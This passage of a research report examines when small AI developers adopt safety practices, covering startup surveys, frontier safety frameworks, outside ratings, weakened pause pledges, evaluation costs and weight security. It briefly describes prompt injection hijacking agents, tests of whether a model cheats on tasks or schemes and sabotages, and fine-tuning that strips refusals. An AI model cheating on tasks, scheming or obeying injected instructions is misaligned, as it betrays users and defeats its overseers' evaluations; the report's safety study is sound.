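A data-sharing arrangement with a large technology firm was the most consistent predictor. Startups with one were 23 percentage points more likely to have principles and 23 points more likely to have turned down business because of them. They were also 15 points more likely to have dropped training data and 10 points more likely to have dismissed an employee. Large firms may pass on their own norms through the programmes they run for startups, or they may prefer partners that already have principles. Bessen and colleagues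 questioned each company only once, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

If the large firms do pass on their norms, that is the kind of outside demand described in the trigger prediction, and it can occur without an accident or a new law. For a frontier developer, the closest equivalent to these partners might be the company that rents it computing power. That company could require safety practices as a condition of access, but none of these studies examined whether suppliers do so.

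### Investors

Evidence on investors is less consistent. The abstract of *Ethical AI Development* says that startups with earlier funding from institutional investors, beyond the seed stage, were more likely to have principles. In the main results, however, these startups were about 25 percentage points less likely to have them. The abstract apparently relies on a further analysis that separates firms by whether they had also raised money before the end of 2019. But adding up the coefficients in that analysis shows that startups with both kinds of funding were still about 17 percentage points less likely to have principles than startups with neither.

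Impink (2024), in *The Role of Ethics in AI Startup Product Development*, reported on a larger sample of 376 startups, 59 percent of which had principles. Costly actions, including dropping data and turning down business, were associated with raising more money afterwards, but having a policy was not. Impink calls a policy a weak signal, presumably because anyone can write one. Investors may therefore reward startups that accept a cost. It is also possible that investors like these startups because they have plenty of customers and can therefore afford to refuse a few.

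The founders in the interviews didn't feel rewarded for being careful. Two of them told Winecoff and Watkins that investors had dismissed their presentations as "science projects" or "high school projects". Others described pressure to report impressive accuracy figures. One said that the figure had to be at least 90 percent, whatever it measured, and explained how to get there. If a model is right 80 percent of the time when it may name three possible answers, let it name five, and the score goes up although the model is the same. (The 80 percent is an illustration, but the switch from three to five is the founder's.)

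Another founder trained and tested models on deliberately varied data so that they would work for more people. This made the company's results look worse than those of competitors that used more uniform data. Pressure from investors made good evaluation a disadvantage, because they couldn't tell whether poor results came from a hard test or a weak model. A frontier developer could face the same problem with safety tests. If it tries harder than its competitors to make its model misbehave, it will probably find more misbehavior, and its published figures will look worse.

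Some founders resisted. One turned down requests from clients and looked for investors with similar values, and several used crowdfunding to keep control of their companies. One founder who was wary of venture capital had seen investors at a previous startup push for publicity when the business needed to grow slowly, another case of experience shaping a choice. Winecoff and Watkins point out that founders can refuse money only if they have other ways of raising it. Reflection has attracted enough investors to be selective, but its computing bill is far too large to crowdfund.

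In Project Liberty Institute's recent *Pioneering VC Survey*, nine in ten venture investors saw a financial opportunity in responsible AI. The institute describes that opportunity as a new category of investment in the infrastructure that makes AI trustworthy. An investor who sees this opportunity may want to own a company that sells safety tools without asking other companies in the portfolio to buy them.

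ImpactAlpha's *VCs agree responsible AI is good business* reports on the wider project behind the survey, which involved more than 200 funds. One partner at a large venture firm said that "move slow to move fast" suited AI better than breaking things. *Investors Backing Venture Capital Are Concerned by the Social Impact of AI* (Fehlinger, 2025) reports that 75 percent of the venture fund investors surveyed in Europe and America saw harm from data and AI as a significant long-term investment risk.

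Amnesty International USA's *Silicon Shadows* examined 12 leading venture firms and startup accelerators. Three mentioned a public commitment to considering responsible technology when they invest, and one said it checked for human rights problems when choosing companies. These results are less impressive than those of the surveys, but both can be accurate because the surveys asked investors what they thought, while Amnesty looked for commitments. An AI startup is more likely to change its practices because of a condition in a funding agreement than because of an investor's opinion, and these surveys offer little evidence that such conditions are common.

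### Customers and incidents

Customers affect what startups work on, but they mostly ask for things they can see. Two language-learning startups told Hopkins and Booth that users expected translations at least as good as Google's. Neither could afford that, so both narrowed what their products did. Customers can also ask for responsible practices. Deng and colleagues describe two studies, from 2024 and 2025, in which people inside companies supported work on explaining a model's decisions once customers wanted it. But explanations, unlike tests for dangerous abilities, mainly benefit the customers who ask for them.

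There is also some evidence that companies act after something goes wrong. In the studies up to about 2022 that Deng and colleagues reviewed, many practitioners had never tested a model for unfair treatment of different groups. When companies did run such tests, it was usually because of a public incident or an employee who cared about the subject. Some developers found bias "by happenstance". Studies since 2023 more often describe regular procedures and dedicated staff. The trigger and experience predictions imply this pattern, but most of the evidence comes from practitioners in general, including those at very large companies.

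Small companies may react differently from large ones. Earlier research found that practitioners at large technology firms worked within structures that responded only to outside pressure. Hopkins and Booth found this less true of smaller organisations, where individual employees had more power to make decisions but fewer resources and less developed ways of checking for bias. One determined engineer at a startup can therefore introduce a practice without waiting for an incident, but the practice may end when that engineer leaves.

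A lack of resources limited even people who knew what to do. Training the same model several times on the same data produces models with different defects, so a developer can train several and release the best. Only one of the people Hopkins and Booth interviewed worked at a company that did this, and that company was publicly listed. An engineering director at a pet-care startup that analysed videos of dogs said the company couldn't afford to. Frontier developers have far more money, but they also train far larger models, so they may be no more able to afford a second full training run.

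Large companies neglect this work too. In a review by Deng and colleagues, more than 120 of the 161 studies mention that companies gave responsible AI a lower priority than other AI development. Deng and colleagues conclude that startups find it even harder to get support for this work. They cite a 2021 study by Crockett and colleagues, in which people at small companies thought that checking for bias was important but the pressure to survive left little room for it. Lack of knowledge therefore can't fully explain the delay.

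### Laws that have not yet taken effect

A company that expects a law may act before the law applies to it. Deng and colleagues report that the prospect of regulation often led companies to write internal policies, create specialist jobs and pay for the work. Employees who wanted more support cited future rules, such as the EU's AI Act, to persuade their managers. A developer that reacts this way could have its processes ready before it reaches the size at which a rule applies.

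Small developers may react less because the argument works especially well, according to the review, in organisations that already have legal and compliance departments, which a startup of 30 people seldom has. The reviewers also warn of "symbolic compliance", in which a company sets up committees and paperwork that satisfy a regulator without changing what it builds.

Founders' reactions to existing rules depended on what they thought of the rules. Most of the founders who spoke to Winecoff and Watkins approved of privacy law, and some protected users' privacy before any strict law required them to. One company avoided markets with strict privacy rules for the time being, though its founder didn't expect that to work for long.

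Founders liked the FDA's approval process for medical AI much less. Nearly all who discussed it found it legally or financially burdensome, and some looked for loopholes or worked in areas where the rules were unclear. The burden contributed to one company's decision to abandon AI products that its founder believed could save lives. But another founder said that customers trusted FDA approval more than statistics. For that company, approval solved the problem that investors had created, because it gave outsiders a way to recognise a careful test.

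Winecoff and Watkins suggest that founders resist rules that conflict with their values. They also offer a simpler explanation, that privacy rules are much the same for everyone, while each FDA application needs its own money and expertise. If the simpler explanation is right, a small AI developer would be more likely to follow a short standard rule than to negotiate separately over each model, whatever its founders believe.

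### Late cost and regret

None of these studies measured whether a practice costs an AI startup more to introduce late, but the review contains some evidence in each direction. Deng and colleagues describe field research in which a team had kept poor records of how it prepared its data and chose its measures of success, and people later struggled to interpret the results. Such records are hard to write afterwards, because the people who made the choices have forgotten their reasons or left.

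Waiting can also make a practice easier to adopt. Practitioners told researchers that free toolkits for testing fairness had made it much easier to start, since earlier teams had to build everything themselves. A startup that put off these tests from 2019 to 2023 could use tools that others had built by then. METR's public template for a safety framework should help late starters in the same way. The prediction that late adoption takes more work may therefore hold for records but not for standard tests, although the delay still leaves users without protection until the tests begin.

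Almost no research has tested whether AI startups regret adopting safety practices late. Bessen and colleagues surveyed startups about what they had done, but their ethics questions didn't cover what the startups wished they had done sooner. Some founders interviewed by Winecoff and Watkins hoped to build their ethical values into their products later but had made little progress. The interviews took place too early to show whether these founders would succeed, or whether they would regret it if they didn't.

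Researchers would have to follow startups as they grow to test regret properly, and almost none have. In the 2021 survey, 75 percent of startups with more than 50 employees had principles, compared with 60 percent of the rest. But these are different companies, and the larger ones may have had principles from the beginning. Impink looked at whether startups later raised money, but not at whether their practices changed.

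In one study reviewed by Deng and colleagues, Vaast interviewed 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023, and they felt that their field had come to take AI ethics more seriously. They were describing a change in the industry, which is easy to confuse with the effects of a company's growth. A startup founded in 2019 that began testing for bias in 2023 may have done so because it had grown, or because such testing had become standard by then. In the second case, a startup founded in 2023 might have tested from its first year.

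The startup evidence is also getting old. At least five of the six studies that Deng and colleagues cite on startups' difficulties appeared between 2020 and 2022. Most of the 161 studies concern older kinds of machine learning, and the reviewers say it is unclear whether the findings apply to companies that build general-purpose models. They call for research inside frontier laboratories and name OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Those are the largest developers, so such research would still leave small ones like Reflection unstudied.

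## Published safety policies and outside ratings of AI developers

Researchers haven't followed small frontier developers from the inside the way they followed startups in Ireland and Silicon Valley. But safety frameworks are public, so a framework's publication date gives a rough idea of when a company began to take severe risks seriously. The date can mislead, since a company may run tests for a year before it publishes a policy, or run hardly any tests after publishing one.

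METR introduced the idea of such a policy in 2023, and a developer first piloted one that September. By March 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed twelve developers that had published one. Most of them had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. The signatories promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds in it at which severe risks would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

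### Ten developers and their first frameworks

The table covers ten developers that are small or once were. Staff numbers are rough and come mostly from press reports of the time. For companies without a framework, each number is from around the time of the Paris deadline, except Inflection's, which is from early 2024.

| Developer | Founded | Where founders worked before | First major model | First public framework | Staff then |
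|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere | 2019 | Google Brain | Models for business customers, 2021 | February 2025 | About 400 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | 2019 | Tsinghua University | GLM-130B, August 2022 | None found | Over 800 |
| Anthropic | 2021 | OpenAI | Claude, March 2023 | September 2023 | About 160 |
| Inflection AI | 2022 | DeepMind, LinkedIn | Inflection-1, June 2023 | None found | About 70 |
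| Magic | 2022 | Business software, student research | LTM-1, June 2023 | July 2024 | About 23 |
| xAI | March 2023 | Tesla and SpaceX (Elon Musk); DeepMind, OpenAI and others (first researchers) | Grok-1, November 2023 | Draft February 2025, final August 2025 | Over 1,000 by the final version |
| Mistral | April 2023 | DeepMind, Meta | Mistral 7B, September 2023 | None found | Under 300 |
| DeepSeek | July 2023 | The hedge fund High-Flyer | DeepSeek Coder, November 2023 | None found | About 200 |
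| Reflection AI | March 2024 | Google DeepMind | Beam, October 2026 | By November 2026 | About 230 |
| Thinking Machines Lab | February 2025 | OpenAI | Inkling, July 2026 | Outline only, full version promised | – |

Safe Superintelligence is missing because little about its work is public. A company marked "None found" may still have a framework. Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, but outsiders may never see them.

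### Whether founders brought the practice with them

The experience prediction implies that founders from laboratories with safety teams should publish frameworks earlier. Anthropic fits this best, since its founders had worked on AI safety at OpenAI and it published the first framework, six months after its first model. Reflection's founders came from Google DeepMind, and it had a framework within weeks of releasing Beam. DeepSeek and Z.ai also fit the prediction, since their founders came from finance and a university, respectively, and neither company has published a framework.

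Mistral is an exception because it has no public framework three years after its first model, although one of its three founders came from DeepMind and the other two from Meta. Cohere's founders had worked at Google Brain, but the company took more than three years from its first product to publish its framework. Magic is an exception in the other direction, since it published a framework when it had about 23 employees and no founder from a large laboratory's safety team. Inflection is a poor test because Microsoft hired most of its staff in March 2024, leaving a company that was barely a frontier developer.

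Seven of the ten companies had founders or first researchers from large AI laboratories. Four of those seven have published a complete framework, compared with one of the other three. If founders' backgrounds made no difference, a gap at least this large in the same direction would still occur about half the time. Counting Thinking Machines' outline as a framework lowers that to about a third, but the evidence is still far too weak to settle the question. Two of the three companies without that background are Chinese, so differences between countries could explain the gap just as well.

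A more basic difficulty is that the Irish managers who introduced the Rational Unified Process had used it in an earlier job, but the founders of Anthropic, Reflection and Mistral left their employers before those companies had published safety frameworks. OpenAI published its first in December 2023, nearly three years after Anthropic's founders left. Laskin and Antonoglou had started Reflection by March 2024, two months before Google DeepMind, their former employer, published its own. Mistral's founders left before any laboratory had one.

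Mira Murati is the clearest exception in the table, since she was still at OpenAI when it adopted its framework. Her company is among those that haven't yet published a full framework. For most of these founders, "experience" can only mean something looser, such as having worked beside people who tested models for dangerous abilities.

Experience is also hard to separate from belief. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they were worried about safety, so they might have written a framework early wherever they had worked before. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Mistral's leaders consistently downplay and sometimes dismiss severe risks from frontier models. They probably know what a safety framework is and don't think they need one. This kind of disagreement hardly came up in the software studies, where developers mostly skipped tests they agreed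 were worth having.

A company also draws on the experience of staff other than its founders. In a January 2026 advert for someone to lead its safety work, nine months before Beam, Reflection AI described its team as coming from DeepMind, OpenAI, Google Brain, Meta, Character.AI and Anthropic. Some of them may have come from companies that already had frameworks, though the founders had not.

The same founders would probably have behaved differently in the late 2020s than in the early 2020s, and the year may matter as much as who the founders are. Anthropic took six months from its first model to its safety framework. Magic took about 13 months, and xAI took 15 to publish a draft and 21 to publish a final version. Cohere, which started selling models before safety frameworks existed, took longest. Reflection released its first model in 2026, when there were a dozen frameworks to copy and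 a free template.

### The Seoul deadline

The Seoul commitments come closest in this field to testing the trigger prediction, because many companies faced the same demand on the same day. Six of the ten companies in the table signed in Seoul, and Magic joined later.

Magic published its framework two months after the summit. Cohere published in February 2025, the month of the deadline. It had sold language models since 2021, so it seems very unlikely that it would have chosen that month without the summit. xAI published a draft the same month, and METR still listed it as a draft in March. Anthropic is the clear exception, because it published eight months before the commitments existed.

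The demand didn't work on everybody. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, list twelve companies that kept the promise to publish and six that hadn't. The six are 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Z.ai and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research body in Abu Dhabi. (IBM and Samsung also signed but are in neither group.)

Five of those six are young AI companies. The twelve include Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and NVIDIA. Small developers were less likely to do what they had promised, and this is some of the more direct evidence that they adopt safety practices later. The Seoul commitments carried no penalty, and a large company has lawyers and policy staff to keep track of such promises. At a startup, someone has to take time off from building the model. But Magic kept its promise with about 23 people,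 so a lack of staff can't fully explain why Mistral and Z.ai didn't keep theirs.

Signing was also voluntary, and a company that already planned to write a framework had less reason to refuse, so the summit may get credit for some frameworks that would have appeared anyway. DeepSeek and Alibaba didn't sign, and neither has published a framework.

The deadline also did not depend on growth. It applied at the same time to Cohere, which had about 400 employees, and Microsoft, which had more than 200,000. In the study of 16 startups by Gralha and colleagues, companies changed their practices when they gained clients, staff or revenue. Here the trigger came from governments, whatever stage the companies had reached.

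Accidents seem to have mattered less for the first frameworks. xAI finished its framework in August 2025, a month after its chatbot posted antisemitic messages, but the draft was already six months old. No other framework in the table came just after an obvious accident at the same company. Reflection and Thinking Machines never signed the Seoul commitments, and by the time they released models, laws in California and the EU had begun to require frameworks from some developers. It isn't clear from the documents whether those laws influenced the two companies.

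### What the newest companies published with their models

Reflection published safety tests for Beam, though the timing is a little uncertain. *Reflection's Beam trails top open models on coding tests* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported on October 6 that the company planned to release the results in a technical report alongside the weights and to open-source the safety tests it had built. The weights came out ten days later. The technical report is dated November, but a Reflection AI job advert mentions a separate safety report and an "Open Safety Framework", which may have appeared earlier.

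Even a few weeks' delay could matter, because nobody can recall the weights if outsiders then find a serious gap in the tests. The delay matters less if the company ran the tests in time, and according to the report, its outside evaluations took place before deployment.

The safety chapter takes up about 40 pages, more than a quarter of the technical report's main text. Besides weapons, hacking and loss of control, Reflection AI covers child safety and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document to hijack an AI agent that reads it. Gray Swan tested how well Beam resisted attacks and whether it cheated on tasks to earn a higher score. Gray Swan also ran a public contest with rewards for successful prompt injections. Irregular tested Beam's hacking ability.

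This is much more than a software startup of 230 people usually writes about testing its first release. Reflection may still have started late, because a well-funded company can buy a lot of testing in the last two months. But the advert for a safety lead suggests somebody was at least planning the work by January.

Thinking Machines took a different route. It tested its models before it had a detailed policy on what the results would mean. In Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the company describes three kinds of test for Inkling and a smaller model, Inkling-Small:

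- Its own staff tested the models on dangerous knowledge, misuse, and harmful requests in 17 languages, including requests made with images and sound.
- Four outside organisations got early access. Scale AI tested general misuse, Handshake AI looked at conversations with vulnerable users, FAR.AI covered weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage.
- The company trained versions of the models to comply with harmful requests, then tested what those versions could do.

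The last of these is especially useful for an open-weight model, because a determined user can remove the refusals that ordinary tests measure. Thinking Machines found that the altered versions gave no help with weapons or hacking beyond what existing open models could provide, and it released the weights.

The company calls its approach a high-level framework, not a complete release standard. It hasn't yet settled what evidence should justify moving from limited access to full release, or what should make it stop. It plans to publish those criteria as it learns from Inkling and later models. The company looks a lot like a software startup that tests its product case by case and writes the procedure down afterwards. This order isn't necessarily bad, because a company that has run the tests once knows which of them are informative. Magic, which wrote its policy early, had much less experience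 to base it on.

If the company leaves the rule until later, it risks deciding what counts as a bad result after seeing the result, when it also has a launch date to meet. By the company's account, releasing Inkling was not a close decision, because stronger models were already available to download. The decision will be harder with a more capable model.

### How the frameworks score

The content of published frameworks can vary greatly. Stelling and colleagues, working at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored all twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each criterion gets a score from 0 percent, for no mention, to 100 percent. Noncommittal wording, such as "may consider", is among the lowest-scoring kinds.

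The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups. Identification covers how a company finds risks, and analysis covers the company's thresholds and how much risk it will accept. Treatment covers safeguards, including security against theft, and governance covers who decides and who checks. The table gives the scores for the five developers that began as AI startups and four large companies.

| Developer | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
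|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Median of all twelve | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |

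Magic and Cohere, the smallest of the twelve developers, score near the bottom. But Naver, one of South Korea's largest internet companies, scores between them, and none of the large technology companies scores above 21 percent. The two best frameworks come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which were startups not long ago. Each had thousands of employees by the time of the study, so their scores are weak evidence of what they would have written when they were small.

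Magic scored higher than Microsoft on identifying risks and slightly higher on analysing them, but far worse on safeguards and governance. xAI similarly had above-average scores for identifying and analysing risks and the lowest score for safeguards. Two or three well-informed people can write a good description of what might go wrong, but a developer that promises to secure the weights, monitor the model after release and have someone independent check the work needs people to do those things. Cohere doesn't follow this pattern, as it scored poorly on everything.

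Cohere says it leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons and the risk of models acting on their own because it considers research on the likelihood of these risks too immature. Most of the other developers gave hardly any reason for their exclusions.

Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best provision that any of the twelve had adopted for each criterion. It would score 54 percent, three times the median. The gap is widest for governance, where it would score 75 percent against a median of 20. It would score only 39 percent for risk analysis, because nobody yet has good methods for it.

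This suggests that waiting could help a small developer's score. A company writing its first framework now could, within a week, borrow a clause on internal audits from one competitor and a clause on risk officers from another. It might then score higher than Anthropic without hiring an auditor. The scores measure what the frameworks promise, and the raters acknowledge that they had no means of checking whether companies did it, or did it well.

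xAI illustrates why that matters. It had committed itself in its framework to sharing evaluation results, but released Grok 4 in July 2025 without the usual document reporting them. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) followed in August. The draft framework had also contained specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and the final version dropped them. Stelling and colleagues note that Grok 4's results on hacking tests would have exceeded the thresholds in the draft.

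All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept, and seven scored zero on internal audits. Only Anthropic described in any detail an executive responsible for managing these risks, so a 30-person company without a risk officer is in the same position as most much larger companies.

The ranking calls for caution, partly because SaferAI helped write one of the frameworks it rated. That framework belongs to G42, an AI group in Abu Dhabi, which came third with 24 percent. Other raters also rank the companies differently because they measure different things. AI Lab Watch, for example, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent, whereas SaferAI placed Meta slightly ahead because Meta's framework contains firmer commitments.

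### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, looks at a wider range of evidence in its AI Safety Index. The Summer 2026 edition assesses nine companies on 37 indicators, including tests for dangerous capabilities and protection for whistleblowers. Seven outside experts graded the companies on evidence collected up to June 3, 2026. Overall scores use the American grade-point scale, where an A is 4.0.

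The index also came with a questionnaire for the companies, and the last column of the table records who answered it.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C+ | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | C- | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | F | D- | Yes |
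| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | F | D- | No |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D- | D | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | F | No |

Two of the three failing companies, DeepSeek and Mistral, are fairly small, which is roughly what the startup finding would predict. But the third, xAI, had over a thousand employees and had become part of SpaceX by then. Alibaba, one of the largest companies in China, scored almost exactly the same as the much smaller Z.ai. The index has too few small companies to separate the effect of size from country, leadership and other factors.

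The overall grade can also hide a developer's grades for risk assessment and its safety framework, which are more relevant here. xAI failed overall but got better grades than Z.ai and Alibaba in both areas. Its overall grade was lower because of other areas, such as governance and harms that had already occurred.

The four companies that didn't answer the questionnaire ranked lowest. If answering were unrelated to rank, the chance of this would be less than one percent. There are at least three possible reasons. Companies with little to report may not bother to reply. Companies that do reply can tell the reviewers about practices that aren't public. Answering is also one of the 37 indicators, so not answering directly lowers a company's score a little.

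The second reason is a problem for anyone using the index to judge small developers. A company with 200 employees and no policy team might test its models carefully and still have nobody free to answer 35 questions. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't always tell poor practice from poor disclosure. It also couldn't assess how well companies protect their model weights, because they rarely publish anything on the subject, so the grades omit one of the three practices that matter most for this question.

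The reviewers also decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator, and their individual grades are confidential, so readers can't tell how far they disagreed. Companies get credit on another indicator for endorsing a 2025 statement, organised by the institute, against building superintelligence. That indicator measures agreement with the institute more than any safety practice, though it is only one of many.

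Large companies did badly as well. No company scored above a C+ overall, and the best grade for preparing for extreme risks from future systems was a D+. The reviewers could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of its executives. They wanted OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to overrule its Safety Advisory Group. A company can evidently have money, staff and written procedures for a long time without settling who has the authority to stop a release.

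Neither rating includes Reflection or Thinking Machines. The Future of Life Institute chose companies partly by how highly their models ranked in April 2026, before either company had released a model, and Stelling and colleagues looked only at companies with safety frameworks. Developers are usually rated because they are prominent or have published a policy. Most small developers meet neither condition in their first years, when we would expect them to be improvising, based on the startup finding.

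### Pledges that weakened as companies grew

Safety pledges have proved less durable than software practices such as automated testing. The software studies mostly assume that a company keeps a practice once it has adopted it, and a startup that has spent months adding automated tests has little reason to delete them.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 committed the company to pause training if its models' abilities got ahead of its safety measures. It then had about 160 employees, and its models were far below the policy's more serious thresholds. In February 2026, when it was far larger, Anthropic released version 3.0, which the Future of Life Institute describes as a "walk-back" of the commitment to pause. The institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if they came close to a red line.

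Some of the new provisions depend on what competitors do. For example, OpenAI's 2025 revision of its framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

This counts against the idea that companies simply become more careful as they mature, though it depends on what "mature" means, since a company can be very good at measuring a risk and still be increasingly reluctant to stop because of it. Anthropic's framework still received the best grade in the index, and the reviewers praised its detail and its commitments to outside audits. Its procedures may well be more thoroughly defined and checked than they were in 2023, but its promise about what it would give up if those procedures revealed a problem became weaker.

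A company gives up almost nothing by pledging to pause while its models are far from the threshold, but keeping the pledge becomes difficult just when it would start to apply. By early 2026 developers were holding back or restricting models that they considered too dangerous for ordinary release, so they could see what keeping such a pledge would mean. The concern in the software studies was that practices such as tests and databases become harder to adopt with delay, whereas these companies adopted their pledges early and found them harder to keep later.

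There are more charitable explanations. The first thresholds were guesses, and a company that has since run hundreds of evaluations may have good reasons to change them. A pause by one careful developer might also achieve little if less careful ones carry on. Stelling and colleagues point out that outsiders can't easily tell sensible revision from backsliding when companies don't list their changes and explain each one. The index's reviewers seem to have been less charitable, calling the changes a "moving goalpost".

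xAI's record is similarly uneven. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports tests for malicious use, loss of control, weapons, hacking and harmful manipulation, which is a good deal more than the company published when it launched Grok 4. Between December 2025 and July 2026 it nevertheless fell from fourth place to seventh in the index. The reviewers objected that it had no tests of whether its models could do AI research. They also found no procedure linking a bad result to a decision about release. It had more evaluations than before, and they still didn't bind it to anything.

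Conditions about competitors are especially weak for small developers. Anthropic or OpenAI may sometimes be the first to reach a dangerous capability, and then they can't use a competitor's release as an excuse. A company in Reflection's position, well behind the leading open models, can nearly always point to someone who has already released something more capable. Thinking Machines used that comparison to justify releasing Inkling, which was reasonable enough for a model that was not at the frontier. But if every developer behind the leader reasons this way, they all end up relying on the leader's decision.

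## What the practices cost, how long they take and when the law requires them

A small developer that didn't want to rely on the leader's decision would have to pay for its own tests and security. For a company that already trains large models, money is probably the easiest part. Reflection spends about $5 million a day on computing, so a year's work from ten evaluators, at an assumed $500,000 each, would cost it as much as one day of computing. It is harder to find ten qualified people and to run their tests early enough for the results to matter.

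### Evaluation

Testing a model takes little computing compared with training it. Reflection AI used about 10,500 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, for four weeks of reinforcement learning. In this stage, a model attempts tasks and training favours the attempts that score well. Running evaluations on 100 more GPUs for the same four weeks would have added less than one percent to the computing used. Some testing software is also free, including the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect, an open-source program for running evaluations. Reflection also planned to release the safety tests it had built for Beam.

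Skilled staff matter more, because a careless test can make a dangerous model look safe. A model given a vague prompt and no tools may fail at something a determined user could get it to do. A company that adopts the free template, METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), therefore promises to use the best available techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, to run open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour, and to include safety margins for what the tests miss.

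Under the template, a company begins assessing risks when it starts pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. It then runs lighter tests at set points, which can include every doubling of effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods), the end of each later training stage, and just before more teams or new tools get access to the model. A model the size of Beam would go through about five doublings between its first 10^23 operations and the end of pretraining. A company can repeat an automated test that often, but not an uplift study with human volunteers. The company does the full assessment before release and, for its most capable model, usually at least every six months afterwards.

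A developer should therefore have its automated tests working before its first large training run. Writing them a year later might take no more effort, but by then the developer would have missed several chances to change its plans.

Filtering training data is a related safeguard that does become much more expensive with delay. Developers remove hazardous material, such as instructions for making pathogens more dangerous, from the text before a model learns from it. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes evidence that filtering prevents misuse of open-weight models more robustly than trying to remove the knowledge after training. Researchers have reversed such removal by training a model on fewer than 100 examples. Filtering works better against complex abilities, such as weapon development, than against simple ones, and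 no developer can be sure of catching all the hazardous material.

But developers have to filter the data before pretraining. If Reflection had found in its final tests that Beam could provide too much information about pathogens, it would have had to filter the data and train the model again. Deutscher (2026), in *Reflection AI debuts open-source Beam model with 501B parameters*, reported that pretraining took just under four weeks on 6,144 GPUs. Repeating that and the reinforcement learning would take nearly two months and cost about $30 million, at an assumed $3 per GPU-hour. This example shows the cost of adopting a practice late more clearly than anything in the software surveys.

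Outside evaluation also takes time to arrange. Under the template, the company gives evaluators its most capable versions of the model, including versions with minimal safety training, as well as the model's written reasoning. A small company would want contracts and secure access in place before sharing these, and a testing firm with several clients may not be free in the two weeks before a launch.

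Government testing has so far gone mainly to large companies. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Small developers may have to hire a private firm to test theirs.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document that companies can sign to show they are following the law, requires outside evaluation. But CSIS notes that signatories may skip it if they can't find adequate experts, or if their model is similar to one already considered safe enough. The first exception is likely to help small companies most, since they are the least likely to get a busy evaluator's attention, but it saves them money without improving the testing of their models.

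### Weight security

The research organisation RAND sorts protection for model weights into five security levels. A company at level 1 can stop amateurs, and one at level 5 could withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. METR summarises level 3 as preventing theft by most malicious attackers.

The August 2025 version of the template shows when a company might need level 3 security. Its example is a model that can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. A company needs level 3 security before it develops such a model, because someone could steal the weights as soon as they exist. It also has to check the identity of customers who want the advanced hacking abilities, but only before it offers them the model.

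An open-weight developer could meet the first requirement but not the second, because anyone can download the model anonymously. If it followed the template's example, it couldn't publish a model that had reached this level. Anthropic's Mythos could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own by April 2026, so it has very probably reached this level. A newcomer that catches up with the frontier will too.

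Restricting who may copy the weights and logging copies take very little work, and a company can have both in place within days. Encrypting the weights, ending unmonitored access and guarding against dishonest employees take longer, because researchers use the weights all day. Suppose 60 engineers have spent two years writing programs that read the weights directly. The company then has to replace or rewrite those programs before it can close off access, while the same engineers are trying to finish the next model. Architecture debt grew in much the same way in the software surveys.

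Renting hardware adds to the difficulty because a developer can control its own passwords but needs the data centre's owner to help with guards, locks and the staff who service the machines. FutureSearch reports that either side can end Reflection's lease at SpaceX's data centre on 90 days' notice, and that Reflection also has a $1 billion deal with Nebius, another computing provider. If SpaceX gave notice, Reflection would have three months to arrange these protections elsewhere.

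A company may not need such protection yet. The template, following the EU's code, drops the security requirement for a model that is worse than one anyone can already download, because a thief could download the better model instead. Beam ranked tenth among open-weight models, so on this reasoning Reflection could have protected it only lightly before release.

But the exemption ends when a developer overtakes the best open model, and the developer may not know it has done so until it tests the finished model, when the weights already exist. A company that waits for the requirement to apply before starting on level 3 will probably have valuable weights under weak protection for months, which would count as toxic debt in the option model.

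Developers that publish their weights have another reason to put off security, because they expect to release the model within weeks. But they would need security most if an evaluation showed that the model was too dangerous to publish. They would then have to guard the weights for as long as the danger lasted, though they may have planned to do so only until launch.

### Safety processes

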